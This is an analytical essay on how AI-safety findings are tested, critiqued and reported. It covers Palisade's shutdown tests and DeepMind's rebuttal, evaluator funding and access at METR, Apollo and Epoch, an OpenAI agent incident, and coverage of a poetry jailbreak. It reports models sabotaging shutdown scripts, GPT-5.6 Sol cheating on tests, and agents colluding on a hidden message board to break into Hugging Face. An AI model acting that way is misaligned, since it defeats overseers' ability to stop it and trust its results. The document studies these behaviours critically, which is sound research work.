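The ransomware paper made no comparisons. Siegel and colleagues never checked which individual attacks showed signs of AI and which did not, and ransomware gangs are unlikely to correct any errors. A small random sample would have been much better than their 2,811 attacks. Investigators could have taken 200 random ransomware cases and recorded whether they found evidence of AI, found none, or had no way to tell. The resulting figure would have been less precise than 80.83% and probably much lower.

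## Palisade Research's shutdown tests

Specialists publicly discredited the ransomware figure without peer review. Online critics also disputed Palisade Research's claim that some AI models resist shutdown, but these critics ran their own experiments, and Palisade ran more in response.

Palisade announced the finding in a thread on X in May 2025, before writing a paper. Within days, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote in his newsletter, Import AI (2025), that some OpenAI models "really don't want to be shutdown". Palisade published a longer account with its code and transcripts on 5 July, and a preprint in September.

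In a fundraising appeal that December, Palisade Research listed coverage of the claim by the BBC, Fox News and the Wall Street Journal, a mention in a New York Times article by Anthropic's chief executive, and a House hearing. At the hearing, Representative Scott Perry cited Palisade as showing that AI sometimes furthers "its goals as opposed to the goals of the people that wrote the code". The critics disputed whether the models had any goals of their own in this experiment.

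### A maths quiz with an off switch

Palisade puts a model in a sandbox, a sealed-off computer on which it can type commands. The model has to solve a few easy arithmetic problems, fetching each with a command, and submit all the answers at the end. Partway through, a message warns that the next request for a problem will shut the machine down. A model that complies makes the request anyway, and a script ends the session. A model that resists might rewrite the script, or change the script's permissions so that it can't run, and then continue with the problems.

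OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown script in 79 of Palisade's first 100 runs, which included no instruction about shutdown. When Palisade then told the models to "allow yourself to be shut down", three of OpenAI's reasoning models still sometimes disabled the script, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro obeyed every time. Grok 3 and two Claude 4 models never resisted, with or without the instruction.

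Readers soon objected that the instructions conflicted, because the models had to finish the quiz but also allow a shutdown that would stop them from finishing it. In response, Palisade tried clearer wordings, which it reported in July. These reduced the behaviour, but OpenAI's codex-mini still prevented shutdown in 47% of runs when told to allow it "even if you have not completed the task".

Two other results were harder to explain. OpenAI trains its models to give a developer's instructions priority over a user's, but when Palisade moved the shutdown instruction from the user's message to the developer's, the models disobeyed it more often. Palisade also added a warning that the computer held the only copy of the model, which would "never run again" after a shutdown. Resistance then rose substantially in every model tested. Palisade mentioned a survival drive as one possible reason, but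 cautioned that the models had probably recognised such an unrealistic warning as fiction.

### Google DeepMind's explanation

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, who study the inner workings of models at Google DeepMind, replied later in July, also in a blog post, *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity*. They argue that the models were trying to finish the job they had been given and didn't know which instruction mattered more.

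The researchers built a similar quiz and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro through it 1,000 times under each of several conditions. They counted a run as compliant only if the model requested the next problem straight after the warning.

| Instructions and timing | Runs in which Gemini complied at once |
|---|---|
| Do the quiz | 7% |
| Do the quiz, but allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Allowing a shutdown comes before everything else, and the way to do it is to request the next problem | 100% |
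| The same, with a warning that a newer model will replace this one, which will be wiped | 100% |
| Do the quiz, with the shutdown coming only after the answers are in | 100% |

They also tested OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini under the three conditions that had worked perfectly, 500 times each, and both models always complied. A model with a strong wish to survive should have resisted most when it faced deletion, and should not have stopped resisting as soon as the quiz was over.

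The last row is probably the best evidence in the exchange because it keeps the wording of the original task and removes only the conflict between finishing and stopping. The third row is harder to interpret because the new instruction both settled which order took priority and told the model how to obey. The researchers had noticed that Gemini sometimes did nothing after the warning, apparently because it took doing nothing to be the way to accept a shutdown. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from clearing up that misunderstanding.

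Google DeepMind also read Gemini's "chain of thought", the working that a reasoning model writes out before it acts. In 89% of the runs where Gemini had been instructed to allow shutdown and didn't comply at once, this working included speculation about whether the warning was part of the real puzzle. However, the researchers used Gemini to classify most of these passages, with people checking a sample, and a model's written working may not reflect what caused its behaviour. Outsiders could not have done the same analysis for o3, because OpenAI keeps that model's full working private.

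The two teams also measured different things. Palisade counted only successful sabotage, while DeepMind's 16% failure rate in the second row includes runs in which Gemini only listed the files or looked at the script, as well as some attempts to disable or rename it. Gemini 2.5 Pro could therefore have a perfect record on Palisade's version of that test but not on DeepMind's.

Each side had a reason to prefer its own account. Palisade exists to warn people about losing control of AI, and its appeal for donations leads with the shutdown result. It had about seven months of funding left at the time. Google sells Gemini, and "the user's instructions were unclear" is a much more comfortable explanation for a developer than "the model wants to live". But both teams published their prompts, so other people could run the test and check the results.

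### Grok 4 still resisted

Palisade added newer models to its preprint, and a 2026 version covered 13, according to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026), a philosophical paper on whether people could switch off a dangerous AI. With no instruction about shutdown, the three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When the user's message told them to allow shutdown, o3 resisted in 2% of runs, GPT-5 in 0% and Grok 4 in 72%. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs when the instruction was clearer, and in 2% when the message added that allowing shutdown should take priority "over literally any other instruction".

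These results support most of DeepMind's explanation. If one sentence about priorities takes a model from 67% to 2%, confusion about priorities must account for most of its behavior. The results also show that clear instructions do not always bring the rate to zero. DeepMind had tried Palisade's July wordings in its own quiz and agreed that they worked less well than DeepMind's wording. It did not claim that its wording would work everywhere, and it acknowledged that the confusion could be masking a mild preference for survival.

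Thorstad gives four reasons not to give the remaining resistance much weight. Nothing in the quiz could cause serious harm, the evidence came from a single study of a single task, most of the resistance came from Grok 4, and DeepMind had eliminated the behaviour with better instructions. The first two are sound. The fourth is weaker, because DeepMind tested its wording on Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini but not on Grok 4, the model that had resisted the clearest instructions.

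The third reason holds only for instructions in the user's message. When Palisade put the instruction in the developer's message, o4-mini resisted in 23.4% of 1,000 runs. That figure appears in a small replication from a one-week project run by the training organisation BlueDot in December 2025. Its author used Palisade's public code and saw resistance in 15% of 100 runs. Chance alone would produce a gap this wide about one time in 18, so the two results are just about compatible. When the author switched to instructions in DeepMind's style, o4-mini never resisted in another 100 runs.

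The replication was limited to one person working for a week on one model, but it reproduced both the effect and the remedy in the same set-up with the same measure. Neither of the larger teams had reported doing this.

By then the two sides disagreed less than the headlines suggested. Palisade's researchers said they agreed with Nanda that the behaviour came largely from a drive to complete the task, and that they had never claimed it came from a general wish to survive. The two sides still disagreed about whether unclear instructions explained all of it. Palisade had also tried harder maths problems, in case the easy ones made the quiz look like a trick, and found almost no difference.

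In February 2026 Palisade Research reported a similar result with a language model controlling a robot. Telling the model to allow shutdown reduced its resistance but, in simulated trials, did not eliminate it. A working paper from the University of California's Berkeley and Santa Cruz campuses went further and reported that models sometimes act to keep other models running. The paper suggested, in a passage quoted by Fortune (2026), that the cause might be "something resembling AI solidarity". The phrase is bold, given the preceding year of argument over whether models' behavior in a simpler quiz showed any wish to survive.

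### Lessons from a chimpanzee

Twelve researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute had warned against such phrases in July 2025. Their paper, *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025), compared research on AI "scheming", in which a model covertly pursues goals its makers did not intend, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language.

Those attempts began with great excitement. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". Herb Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, hoped his own chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, would one day interpret for wild apes. Terrace recorded every session, which was unusual for the field. When he reviewed the videos, he found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. Nim's famous 16-sign sentence was a long demand for an orange. Terrace published his negative results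 and the funding dried up.

Summerfield and colleagues see four of the same faults in work on scheming: researchers rely on anecdotes, often lack hypotheses and control conditions, have no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describe results in words that imply beliefs and desires. The critics add that concerned researchers in a close-knit community may see what they fear. The critique was itself a preprint, and as far as the critics could tell, none of the main studies they cited as evidence of scheming had passed peer review either.

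"Lessons from a Chimp" uses Palisade's shutdown claim as one example and cites the X thread for it. The paper's criticism of anecdotal evidence does not really fit this case, because Palisade gave counts and published unfiltered transcripts, roughly as Herbert Terrace did with his videos of the chimpanzee Nim. Its criticism about controls fits the May announcement better. Palisade had compared runs with and without the instruction to allow shutdown, but it had not tried moving the shutdown to the end of the quiz. DeepMind later did that.

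The critics compare the shutdown tests to a case where a model has orders to recommend one dessert and then learns that another is better. Nobody would call the model a threat to humanity for wavering between the two, yet the conflict has the same form as one between finishing a task and shutting down. They think much of the alarm over the shutdown results comes from the menacing cover story.

The comparison fits the first experiment, in which the models had two orders and were not told which took priority. It fits the later ones less well. A waiter who is told "stop recommending the trifle, even if you haven't finished" and keeps recommending it is no longer choosing between two equal instructions. The content of the orders also matters. A model that handles conflicting orders badly is harmless in a restaurant but possibly dangerous when one of the orders is to stop, regardless of what happens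 inside the model. DeepMind made a similar point when it called its findings evidence of accident risk.

A control modelled on the dessert example would keep the obstacle but remove the shutdown. The warning could say that the next request will close the quiz but leave the computer and the model running. If models interfered just as often, the shutdown would play no part in their behaviour, but if they interfered much less, the survival hypothesis would look stronger than it does now.

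The complaint about language applies more to those who repeated Palisade's claim than to Palisade itself. Import AI's phrase "really don't want" goes well beyond the data. Palisade's "sabotage" also suggests intent, but it is hard to think of a neutral word for rewriting a shutdown script after an order to leave it alone.

### Showing that something can happen

Palisade's best defence is that its tests are informative even if nobody knows why a model disables its off switch. The behaviour is a defect even while researchers disagree about its cause.

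Palisade's claim is that a model can fail to allow shutdown under some conditions, and a few well-documented runs are enough to establish that. Its transcripts show this behaviour in several models. Before May 2025 a developer might have assumed that a model would always allow shutdown when told to, and DeepMind's reply gives no grounds for returning to that assumption. A developer can also learn from the two posts to tell a model that shutdown comes first and explain how to comply.

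A claim about how often something happens needs a fair sample of the situations it covers. Palisade's 79 out of 100 is the frequency with which o3 resisted shutdown during one quiz under one set of instructions. It does not mean that o3 would resist 79% of shutdowns in ordinary use, and Grok 4's 2% does not mean that one in 50 attempts to stop it would fail. No one has a list of real shutdowns to sample from. These results are easy to misread because an existence claim, which says only that something can happen, looks like a frequency claim when it includes a percentage.

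The significance of an existence claim also depends on how long the researchers searched. Suppose two labs each report a prompt that makes a model disable its off switch in 79% of runs. If one lab found its prompt on the second attempt and the other after 500, the first result is much more worrying, because ordinary users could easily stumble on something similar. Palisade's researchers later said that they had found the behaviour in about the second thing they tried, and that readers could reasonably be sceptical without knowing this. They were right, and they should have included this detail in the original announcement.

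Summerfield and colleagues accept that a single case can reveal a risk, but argue that only repetition can distinguish a tendency from an accident. They give the example of a tennis player who calls a good serve out, which could be cheating or a single mistake. Palisade's result meets that standard, since it occurred repeatedly and other people reproduced it. It does not meet the more demanding standard of predicting what the same models will do in a different situation. Palisade concedes this in its fundraising appeal, writing that current studies of behaviour mostly produce existence proofs and leave open when and why models act as they do. It planned to spend 2026 systematically varying prompts and environments.

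### Faster than referees, and messier

The public argument was a fast substitute for peer review. Palisade answered its first critics with new experiments about six weeks after the thread, and DeepMind published its reply the same month. In that time, a journal might not have found referees. Thorstad cites a 2026 version of Palisade's paper, and any referees who reviewed it did so late in the main dispute or after it.

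The critics also did more than Nature's referees did for the emergent misalignment paper. Rajamanoharan and Nanda rebuilt the experiment, proposed another explanation and tested it 1,000 times per condition. They could do this because the quiz was cheap to run, the models were commercially available and Palisade had released many of its transcripts. The same conditions would not have helped them test Icaro Lab's poems, which the lab withheld.

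An editor would probably have made both teams report their results by the same measure. If DeepMind had counted successful sabotage as well as instant compliance, readers could have seen how much of Gemini's 16% was sabotage and how much was looking around. An editor might also have asked for DeepMind's exact wording on Grok 4. Both teams say their exchanges were friendly, but they did not fill these gaps.

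Peer review requires authors to answer referees, but nobody was required to answer questions about Palisade's tests. Palisade chose to reply, and DeepMind investigated because the result surprised its staff. A less famous claim might not have prompted any experiments.

The biggest loss was not having a corrected record. The argument is spread over a thread, several blog posts, their comments and successive versions of a preprint, and even careful people lose track of the order. For example, the BlueDot write-up places DeepMind's reply after the September preprint, but the reply came about two months before it. When Palisade released its later experiments, Landymore's *Research Paper Finds That Top AI Systems Are Developing a "Survival Drive"* gave the explanation that Palisade thought unlikely. TRT World's *Advanced AI models show "survival-like" behaviours, researchers warn* reported that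 Grok 4 and o3 had resisted clarified instructions, but the article did not mention DeepMind.

Both sides did eventually reach a general audience in the same article. Digi24's *De ce refuză unele modele de inteligență artificială să fie oprite*, a Romanian summary of an article by the psychologist Peter J. Marshall, describes one experiment in which clear priorities ended the resistance and a much larger one in which some remained, and calls the reason an open question. That is a fair account of the evidence, but a reader who saw only the "survival drive" headline had no link to it. Palisade could fix this with little effort by publishing a single dated page that lists each version of the claim, the main criticisms and its current view, and linking to that page from the original thread.

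## METR, Apollo Research and Epoch AI: money, access and the right to publish

Palisade did not need permission for its shutdown tests because it used commercially available models. But it could not read o3's full reasoning or see how OpenAI had trained the model. Evaluators who want that information have to agree on terms with the developer, and those terms affect what the public learns.

### What a developer can give and take away

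The most obvious tie between an evaluator and a developer is a fee, since a developer that pays for an evaluation can hire someone else next time. Free computing credits create a similar tie if the evaluator has planned a year of experiments around them. Early access to an unreleased model is also very valuable to an evaluator, and it is easy for a developer to grant or withdraw. In return, developers usually want to read the report before publication and sometimes to remove parts of it. Evaluators and developers also hire from the same small pool of people, so a researcher may be testing a company where they hope to work next year.

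Even an honest evaluator who has a week of access and two worrying results will probably look hardest for an innocent explanation of the result that would upset the host most.

METR refuses fees. Its donors include the Audacious Project (housed at TED), several large American foundations and people from the trading firm Jane Street. The UK's AI Security Institute also funds METR, and a small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office on measuring the risk of losing control of AI. Its founder, Beth Barnes, has written that METR must compete with the AI companies for staff, which makes independence expensive.

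An evaluator that refuses fees still needs access to the models it tests. In *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR labels each of its model evaluations as either a partnership or done without company involvement. Of the 15 evaluations it lists from March 2023 to September 2026, 12 were partnerships, including every evaluation of an OpenAI or Anthropic model. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen models, which anyone can download.

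In February, METR (2026) described a policy under which only the researchers testing a partner's unreleased model know which model it is, and they use a codename for it. This protects the developer but leaves fewer colleagues able to spot a mistake.

Apollo Research, which studies whether models scheme against their developers, generally charges its clients. According to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), the price is a fair market rate and never depends on the result. Beyond these fees, Apollo takes no grants or investments from companies it evaluates, and staff with a financial interest in a company take no part in evaluating it. Apollo also offers a monitoring tool called Watcher, which gives it some of a security vendor's interest in customers being worried.

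Relying on donors and charging developers are both defensible. Donors may tire of paying for work that also benefits very rich companies, whereas developers' fees could fund evaluations indefinitely. But an evaluator that can afford to lose a client providing 5% of its income probably can't afford to lose one providing 60%. Apollo's published policy doesn't limit the share of its income that can come from one developer.

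### Who paid for FrontierMath

In November 2024 Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks AI progress, announced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch had commissioned the problems from mathematicians and kept them unpublished so that models could not learn the answers in training. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved about 25% of them, up from less than 2% for earlier models. Epoch did not add to its paper that OpenAI had funded the benchmark until after this announcement.

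Most people heard about this in January 2025, when an Epoch contractor complained on the forum LessWrong that many of the mathematicians had not known either. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, replied that the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3. Epoch had told only some contributors that an AI company was paying, and it had not named the company. Besiroglu called this a mistake and said Epoch should have negotiated harder for permission to tell contributors.

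OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions. Besiroglu said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train models on them. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed the o3 result was genuine but said Epoch could not vouch for it before running its own test on problems OpenAI had not seen.

A company can benefit from having the problems even if it keeps a promise not to train on them. Suppose it has 20 versions of a model, each with a 10% chance of solving any given problem, and tests them all on the same 300 problems. By luck alone, the best version will score about 13% on average. If the company releases that version and quotes that score, it overstates the model's ability even though it never trained on the problems.

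Nobody has shown that OpenAI misused the problems. The public version of o3 scored only about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025. OpenAI had announced a higher figure, but for an earlier version, probably run with more computing power, so the gap is not evidence of cheating.

Epoch now publishes a list of its donors and clients. Epoch AI's *Funders* promises to disclose all research sponsorship and data access agreements with industry, a policy that would have ruled out the secrecy of 2024. The list includes evaluations for Google DeepMind and xAI, and further work with OpenAI in 2026, including an audit of the FrontierMath data.

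Epoch AI's funding list gives amounts for donations, such as $22.7 million from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving in October 2026, but not for contracts with companies. Readers therefore know that OpenAI is a client but not how much money Epoch would lose without it. Epoch also discloses that it invests some of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks, as part of a diversified portfolio. It reasons that these stocks would pay off when its work matters most, but they are an awkward holding because its findings could influence how people value those companies.

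### METR corrects its own numbers

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Task length is the time a skilled person takes. METR gives a model software tasks of different lengths, fits a curve to its successes and failures, and finds the length at which the predicted success rate is 50%.

In March 2026 METR made a fix that cut its time-horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%, and it published a note called *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*. The reduction was small compared with the uncertainty in these estimates. METR published it even though it made the lab's most widely quoted results less dramatic.

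In June a much bigger problem arose with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) caught it cheating more often than any other public model tested with the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate depended almost entirely on how it counted such runs.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
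| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that would each take a person 30 hours. It solves three without cheating, fails three and cheats on four. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 30%, so its horizon is shorter than 30 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70% and the horizon is longer. Excluding the four cheating runs, it solved three out of six, and the horizon is about 30 hours.

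METR said that none of the three figures was a robust measurement. It could have published only the 11.3-hour figure, since that came from its standard method, and few readers would have known to ask for the other two.

METR still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research. Because its own measurement was in doubt, METR relied partly on the long-term trend in AI progress and partly on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied. The conclusion may well be right, but some of the evidence for it came from the company METR was evaluating.

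OpenAI's communications and legal teams also had to approve the text. METR said in a footnote that both sides understood the review to be about confidential information, and that it led to no change in conclusions or tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

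There is good evidence that METR will criticise a company it depends on. In May it reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report that dealt with AI speeding up AI research. METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, and objected to the small sample and wording of a staff survey, among other things. Five months later Anthropic gave METR more access.

### Six days at OpenAI

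In July 2026 OpenAI ran a hacking benchmark on tens of thousands of AI agents at once. It had meant to keep them isolated, but about 1,200 of them communicated through an improvised message board, and about 700 of these took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. METR then called for independent investigations of such incidents and acknowledged that a full one might take weeks or months, as The Decoder reported. On 29 July OpenAI agreed to a much smaller investigation.

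Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, carried out the investigation reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). It involved three visits to OpenAI totaling six days. The investigators took no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits.

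The agreement covered seven questions, including which models took part, how they reasoned and whether they concealed what they did. OpenAI itself requested the question of whether the benchmark had contributed to the behaviour. The answer was largely yes, which is the answer a developer would prefer. An estimated 30–40% of the benchmark's tasks could not be solved in the permitted way, which drove agents to look for ways to cheat.

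That finding is useful, but the agreement excluded questions that could have embarrassed OpenAI more. The investigators could not look into how the behaviour arose in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, or whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern. In November California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general called the attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. This is an allegation in a lawsuit, but it concerns the wider pattern that the investigators were not allowed to examine.

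#### What the investigators saw

For the first two visits, OpenAI provided about 285 transcripts of individual agents' work, which it had found by searching for signs of intrusion. This selection would make taking part in the attack look typical. After Wijk and colleagues pointed out the gaps, OpenAI added a larger set, which it had found with a simple search for agents that used the message board. Wijk's team ended up with about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million entries from the board.

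They then checked how complete this material was by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. From this they estimated that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Other evaluators could run the same check with little effort whenever a company chooses the data.

The investigators also corrected mistakes on the extra visits. They had at first taken "PHASEONE" for a stage in one of the agents' projects, and learned only on the third visit that it was an agent's name.

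They still had to take some things on trust. They could not query the unreleased model that accounted for about 95% of the attacking agents, or retrieve data from OpenAI's systems themselves. OpenAI assured them that the transcripts were unredacted, and they saw no sign that this was false. But about 7% of the transcripts contained actions that the agents had falsified, apparently as small tests.

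Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material. METR had often caught this model cheating in June, and copies of it made up about 5% of the attackers. Wijk and colleagues found errors in its analysis and could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them. They saw no other way to get through so much data in the time they had, and that is a good argument for giving investigators more time.

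#### Who controlled the text

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of the scope and terms. The investigators' private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version. The investigators paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases. They state that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

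Wijk and colleagues made changes to emphasis and tone after OpenAI commented on their report. In a footnote, they say they knew the report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected their judgement while drafting and negotiating redactions. They stand by their substantive claims. Few authors admit this in print, and the admission makes the rest of the report more believable. It also shows that an evaluator who takes no fee can still feel pressure to keep a developer's goodwill.

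### Rules for evaluators

Disclosure is the easiest remedy. It would have prevented most of the FrontierMath affair, and it lets readers of METR's reports see what OpenAI could have blocked. But the evaluator must be free to disclose, and Epoch's original contract forbade it.

A developer can also control what is published without editing the evaluator's report, by choosing which findings to include in its own. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it reports outside testers' findings "where possible and relevant" in its system cards, the documents it publishes with new models.

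Several groups have tried to set common rules. In December 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, whose founding members include METR and Transluce, published AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum levels of access, transparency and independence. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), a group of nine countries and the EU, issued best-practice guidance for outside evaluators. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry body, recommends outside assessments only "where appropriate", which leaves the decision to its members.

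Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators test a developer's specific safety claims and publish the results. A claim such as "our models have not tried to undermine their safeguards during internal use" is specific enough to be proven false. But a developer may never make the claim that most needs testing. If it doesn't claim that its monitoring covers every internal use of a model, evaluators won't check for unmonitored uses.

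All these rules are voluntary, and a developer that dislikes them can look for a less demanding evaluator.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. That month both companies also signed a voluntary White House accord that included a pledge to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

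Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the main argument for placing evaluators inside AI companies. Outsiders have usually tested a finished model shortly before release, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running inside OpenAI, and most were copies of a model the company never meant to release. Much of the risk also depends on how a company monitors its models and reacts to warnings, which evaluators cannot learn by prompting a model.

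The consulting firm Accenture was an odd choice for Anthropic's first named evaluator. Anthropic pays Accenture for the work, and the two already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess. Anthropic itself says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is big enough to survive without Anthropic's business but surely wants to keep it.

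METR is a more convincing choice. Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish its results. By mid-November METR had published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic.

The team has six people. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs compared the team unfavourably with the large groups of examiners who work inside banks. Six people cannot audit a whole AI company, but they may be able to answer one or two important questions well.

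#### OpenAI's narrower version

On 16 November OpenAI named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from trial and error. It may set its own priorities within that run. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Apollo is sending six people for four months to find out whether models could secretly work against the company, and whether anyone would notice.

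The fourth assessor, Goodfire, analyses the inner workings of models. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will publish some. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought this looked much like contract work. He also repeated a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down.

Critics said this was not what Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied in the same report, Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), that no standards for embedded evaluations existed yet and that it expected to deepen the arrangements. It added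 that assessors could ask to speak to staff it had not approved in advance.

OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed, as Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) pointed out. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, and the article discloses this.)

Conversations with staff are likely to be the hardest part. In October, OpenAI fired three employees for mishandling sensitive company information. Two of them believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed, according to a CNBC report republished as Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Either way, their former colleagues may now hesitate to tell an evaluator anything awkward.

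Apollo's terms also restrict how it can use such information. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a weekend. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits the conclusions, but may not repeat what the engineer said.

Apollo otherwise got better terms than METR had in June. The table compares what the companies could control in four projects, including METR's pilot study of the risk from AI agents inside AI companies.

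| Project | What the company could control |
|---|---|
| METR's pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | Which non-public evidence appeared, but not the editing |
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol | Approval of the text, with a legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information |
| Wijk and colleagues on the Hugging Face attack | The seven questions, and removal of any non-public information except the general scope and terms |
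| Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), with OpenAI | Removal of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable |

Apollo may also explain publicly how any removals affect its conclusions. This right matters because readers won't know to be careful with a conclusion unless Apollo tells them that the company removed the evidence for it.

### Freedom outside, evidence inside

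The right to publish everything is of little use to an evaluator who has only a customer's access. Wijk and colleagues had far more access, including to reasoning that OpenAI shows to almost nobody, but other researchers cannot repeat their analysis.

Outsiders are therefore the better source on how a released model behaves, because others can rerun their tests. Only evaluators with inside access can independently assess training, internal use and monitoring. Their criticisms of a developer deserve more weight than their reassurances. METR, for example, needs Anthropic's goodwill, so its criticism of the company's risk report is stronger evidence than an equally well-argued reassurance would have been.

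Independent replication would also help, and it doesn't require publishing secrets. OpenAI has given its four assessors mostly separate tasks, which lets them examine more issues but means that few of their findings will be checked by a second assessor. It could instead give two of them the same logs and question, keep them from conferring until both had finished, and let both publish.

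## How news organisations report unreviewed tests

Most people will hear about an evaluator's published results from a news article. The reporter may have only a few hours to decide how far to trust a test that nobody outside the lab has checked. Icaro Lab's poetry study is a good case for studying how reporters handle this, because many outlets worked from the same preprint.

### Six articles about the same poems

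Nautilus' *ChatGPT's Biggest Foe* (2025) explained the method well. It called the paper a preprint, described how judge models and people labelled the answers, and gave the success rates for both prose (8%) and verse (43%). It didn't mention DexAI, the company behind the lab. eWeek's *AI's Safety Barriers Undermined by Poetic Jailbreaks* (2025) called DexAI a company and included a statement from Google DeepMind, but left out that the study hadn't been peer reviewed. BGR's *You Can Use Poetry To Trick AI Chatbots* called DexAI an "AI ethics institute" in its first paragraph and noted further down that the paper was "still awaiting peer review".

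PC Gamer's *Poets are now cybersecurity threats* covered the results in surprising detail for a games magazine. Engadget's *AI chatbots can be tricked with poetry to ignore their safety guardrails* was much shorter, and DW built its article around an interview with one of the researchers, Federico Pierucci.

| Outlet | Said the study was unreviewed | Called DexAI a company | Gave the range between models | Quoted an outside expert | Reported company replies |
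|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nautilus | "Preprint", unexplained | Not named | Partly | No | No |
| eWeek | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| BGR | Yes | No | Yes, but not the 62% | No | No |
| PC Gamer | No | Named, not described | Yes | No | No |
| DW | No | Not named | No percentages | No | No |
| Engadget | No | Not named | In words only | No | No |

None of the six news reports quoted a named specialist who had not worked on the study. Critics were easy to find, since David Gerard had attacked the preprint on his blog a week before eWeek's article appeared. A security researcher reading the paper could have asked within minutes how the models responded to the same 20 requests written in prose.

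Even the outlets that identified DexAI as a company did not always make its commercial interest clear. eWeek and Euronews (2025) both called it an "ethical AI company", which sounds like praise and doesn't tell readers what it sells. The regulatory news service MLex called it "an AI safety evaluation company". This was more useful because MLex also reported the researchers' view that the leading developers fall short of the standards in the EU's AI Act, and readers could see that this criticism came from a company that evaluates AI safety.

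Several articles misreported which subjects the 62% success rate covered. Euronews wrote that the 20 poems asked for things like hate speech and instructions for self-harm, and Engadget included child sexual abuse material in its list of subjects. Those subjects came from the separate benchmark prompts, which had a 43% success rate in verse. Nautilus distinguished between the two sets.

Even reporters who read the preprint closely repeated its mistakes. BGR copied the preprint's miscount of the models that failed on more than 70% of the poems. BGR, Nautilus and PC Gamer all reported the preprint's claim that smaller models resist poetry better, which has very little support in the data. Engadget and DW avoided that error only because they went into less detail.

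Some outlets also drew on other outlets' reporting. Engadget took quotes from an interview in Wired, and eWeek took one from the Guardian. The Week's *Poems can force AI to reveal how to make nuclear weapons* was a digest of other outlets' articles. The article says only that an unnamed AI described how to build "what sounds like a nuclear weapon", a doubt missing from the headline. The OECD's incident monitor then recorded the story with a summary that it labels as AI-generated. Readers who see the same claim in several places may assume that each outlet checked it independently.

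### Did only Anthropic reply?

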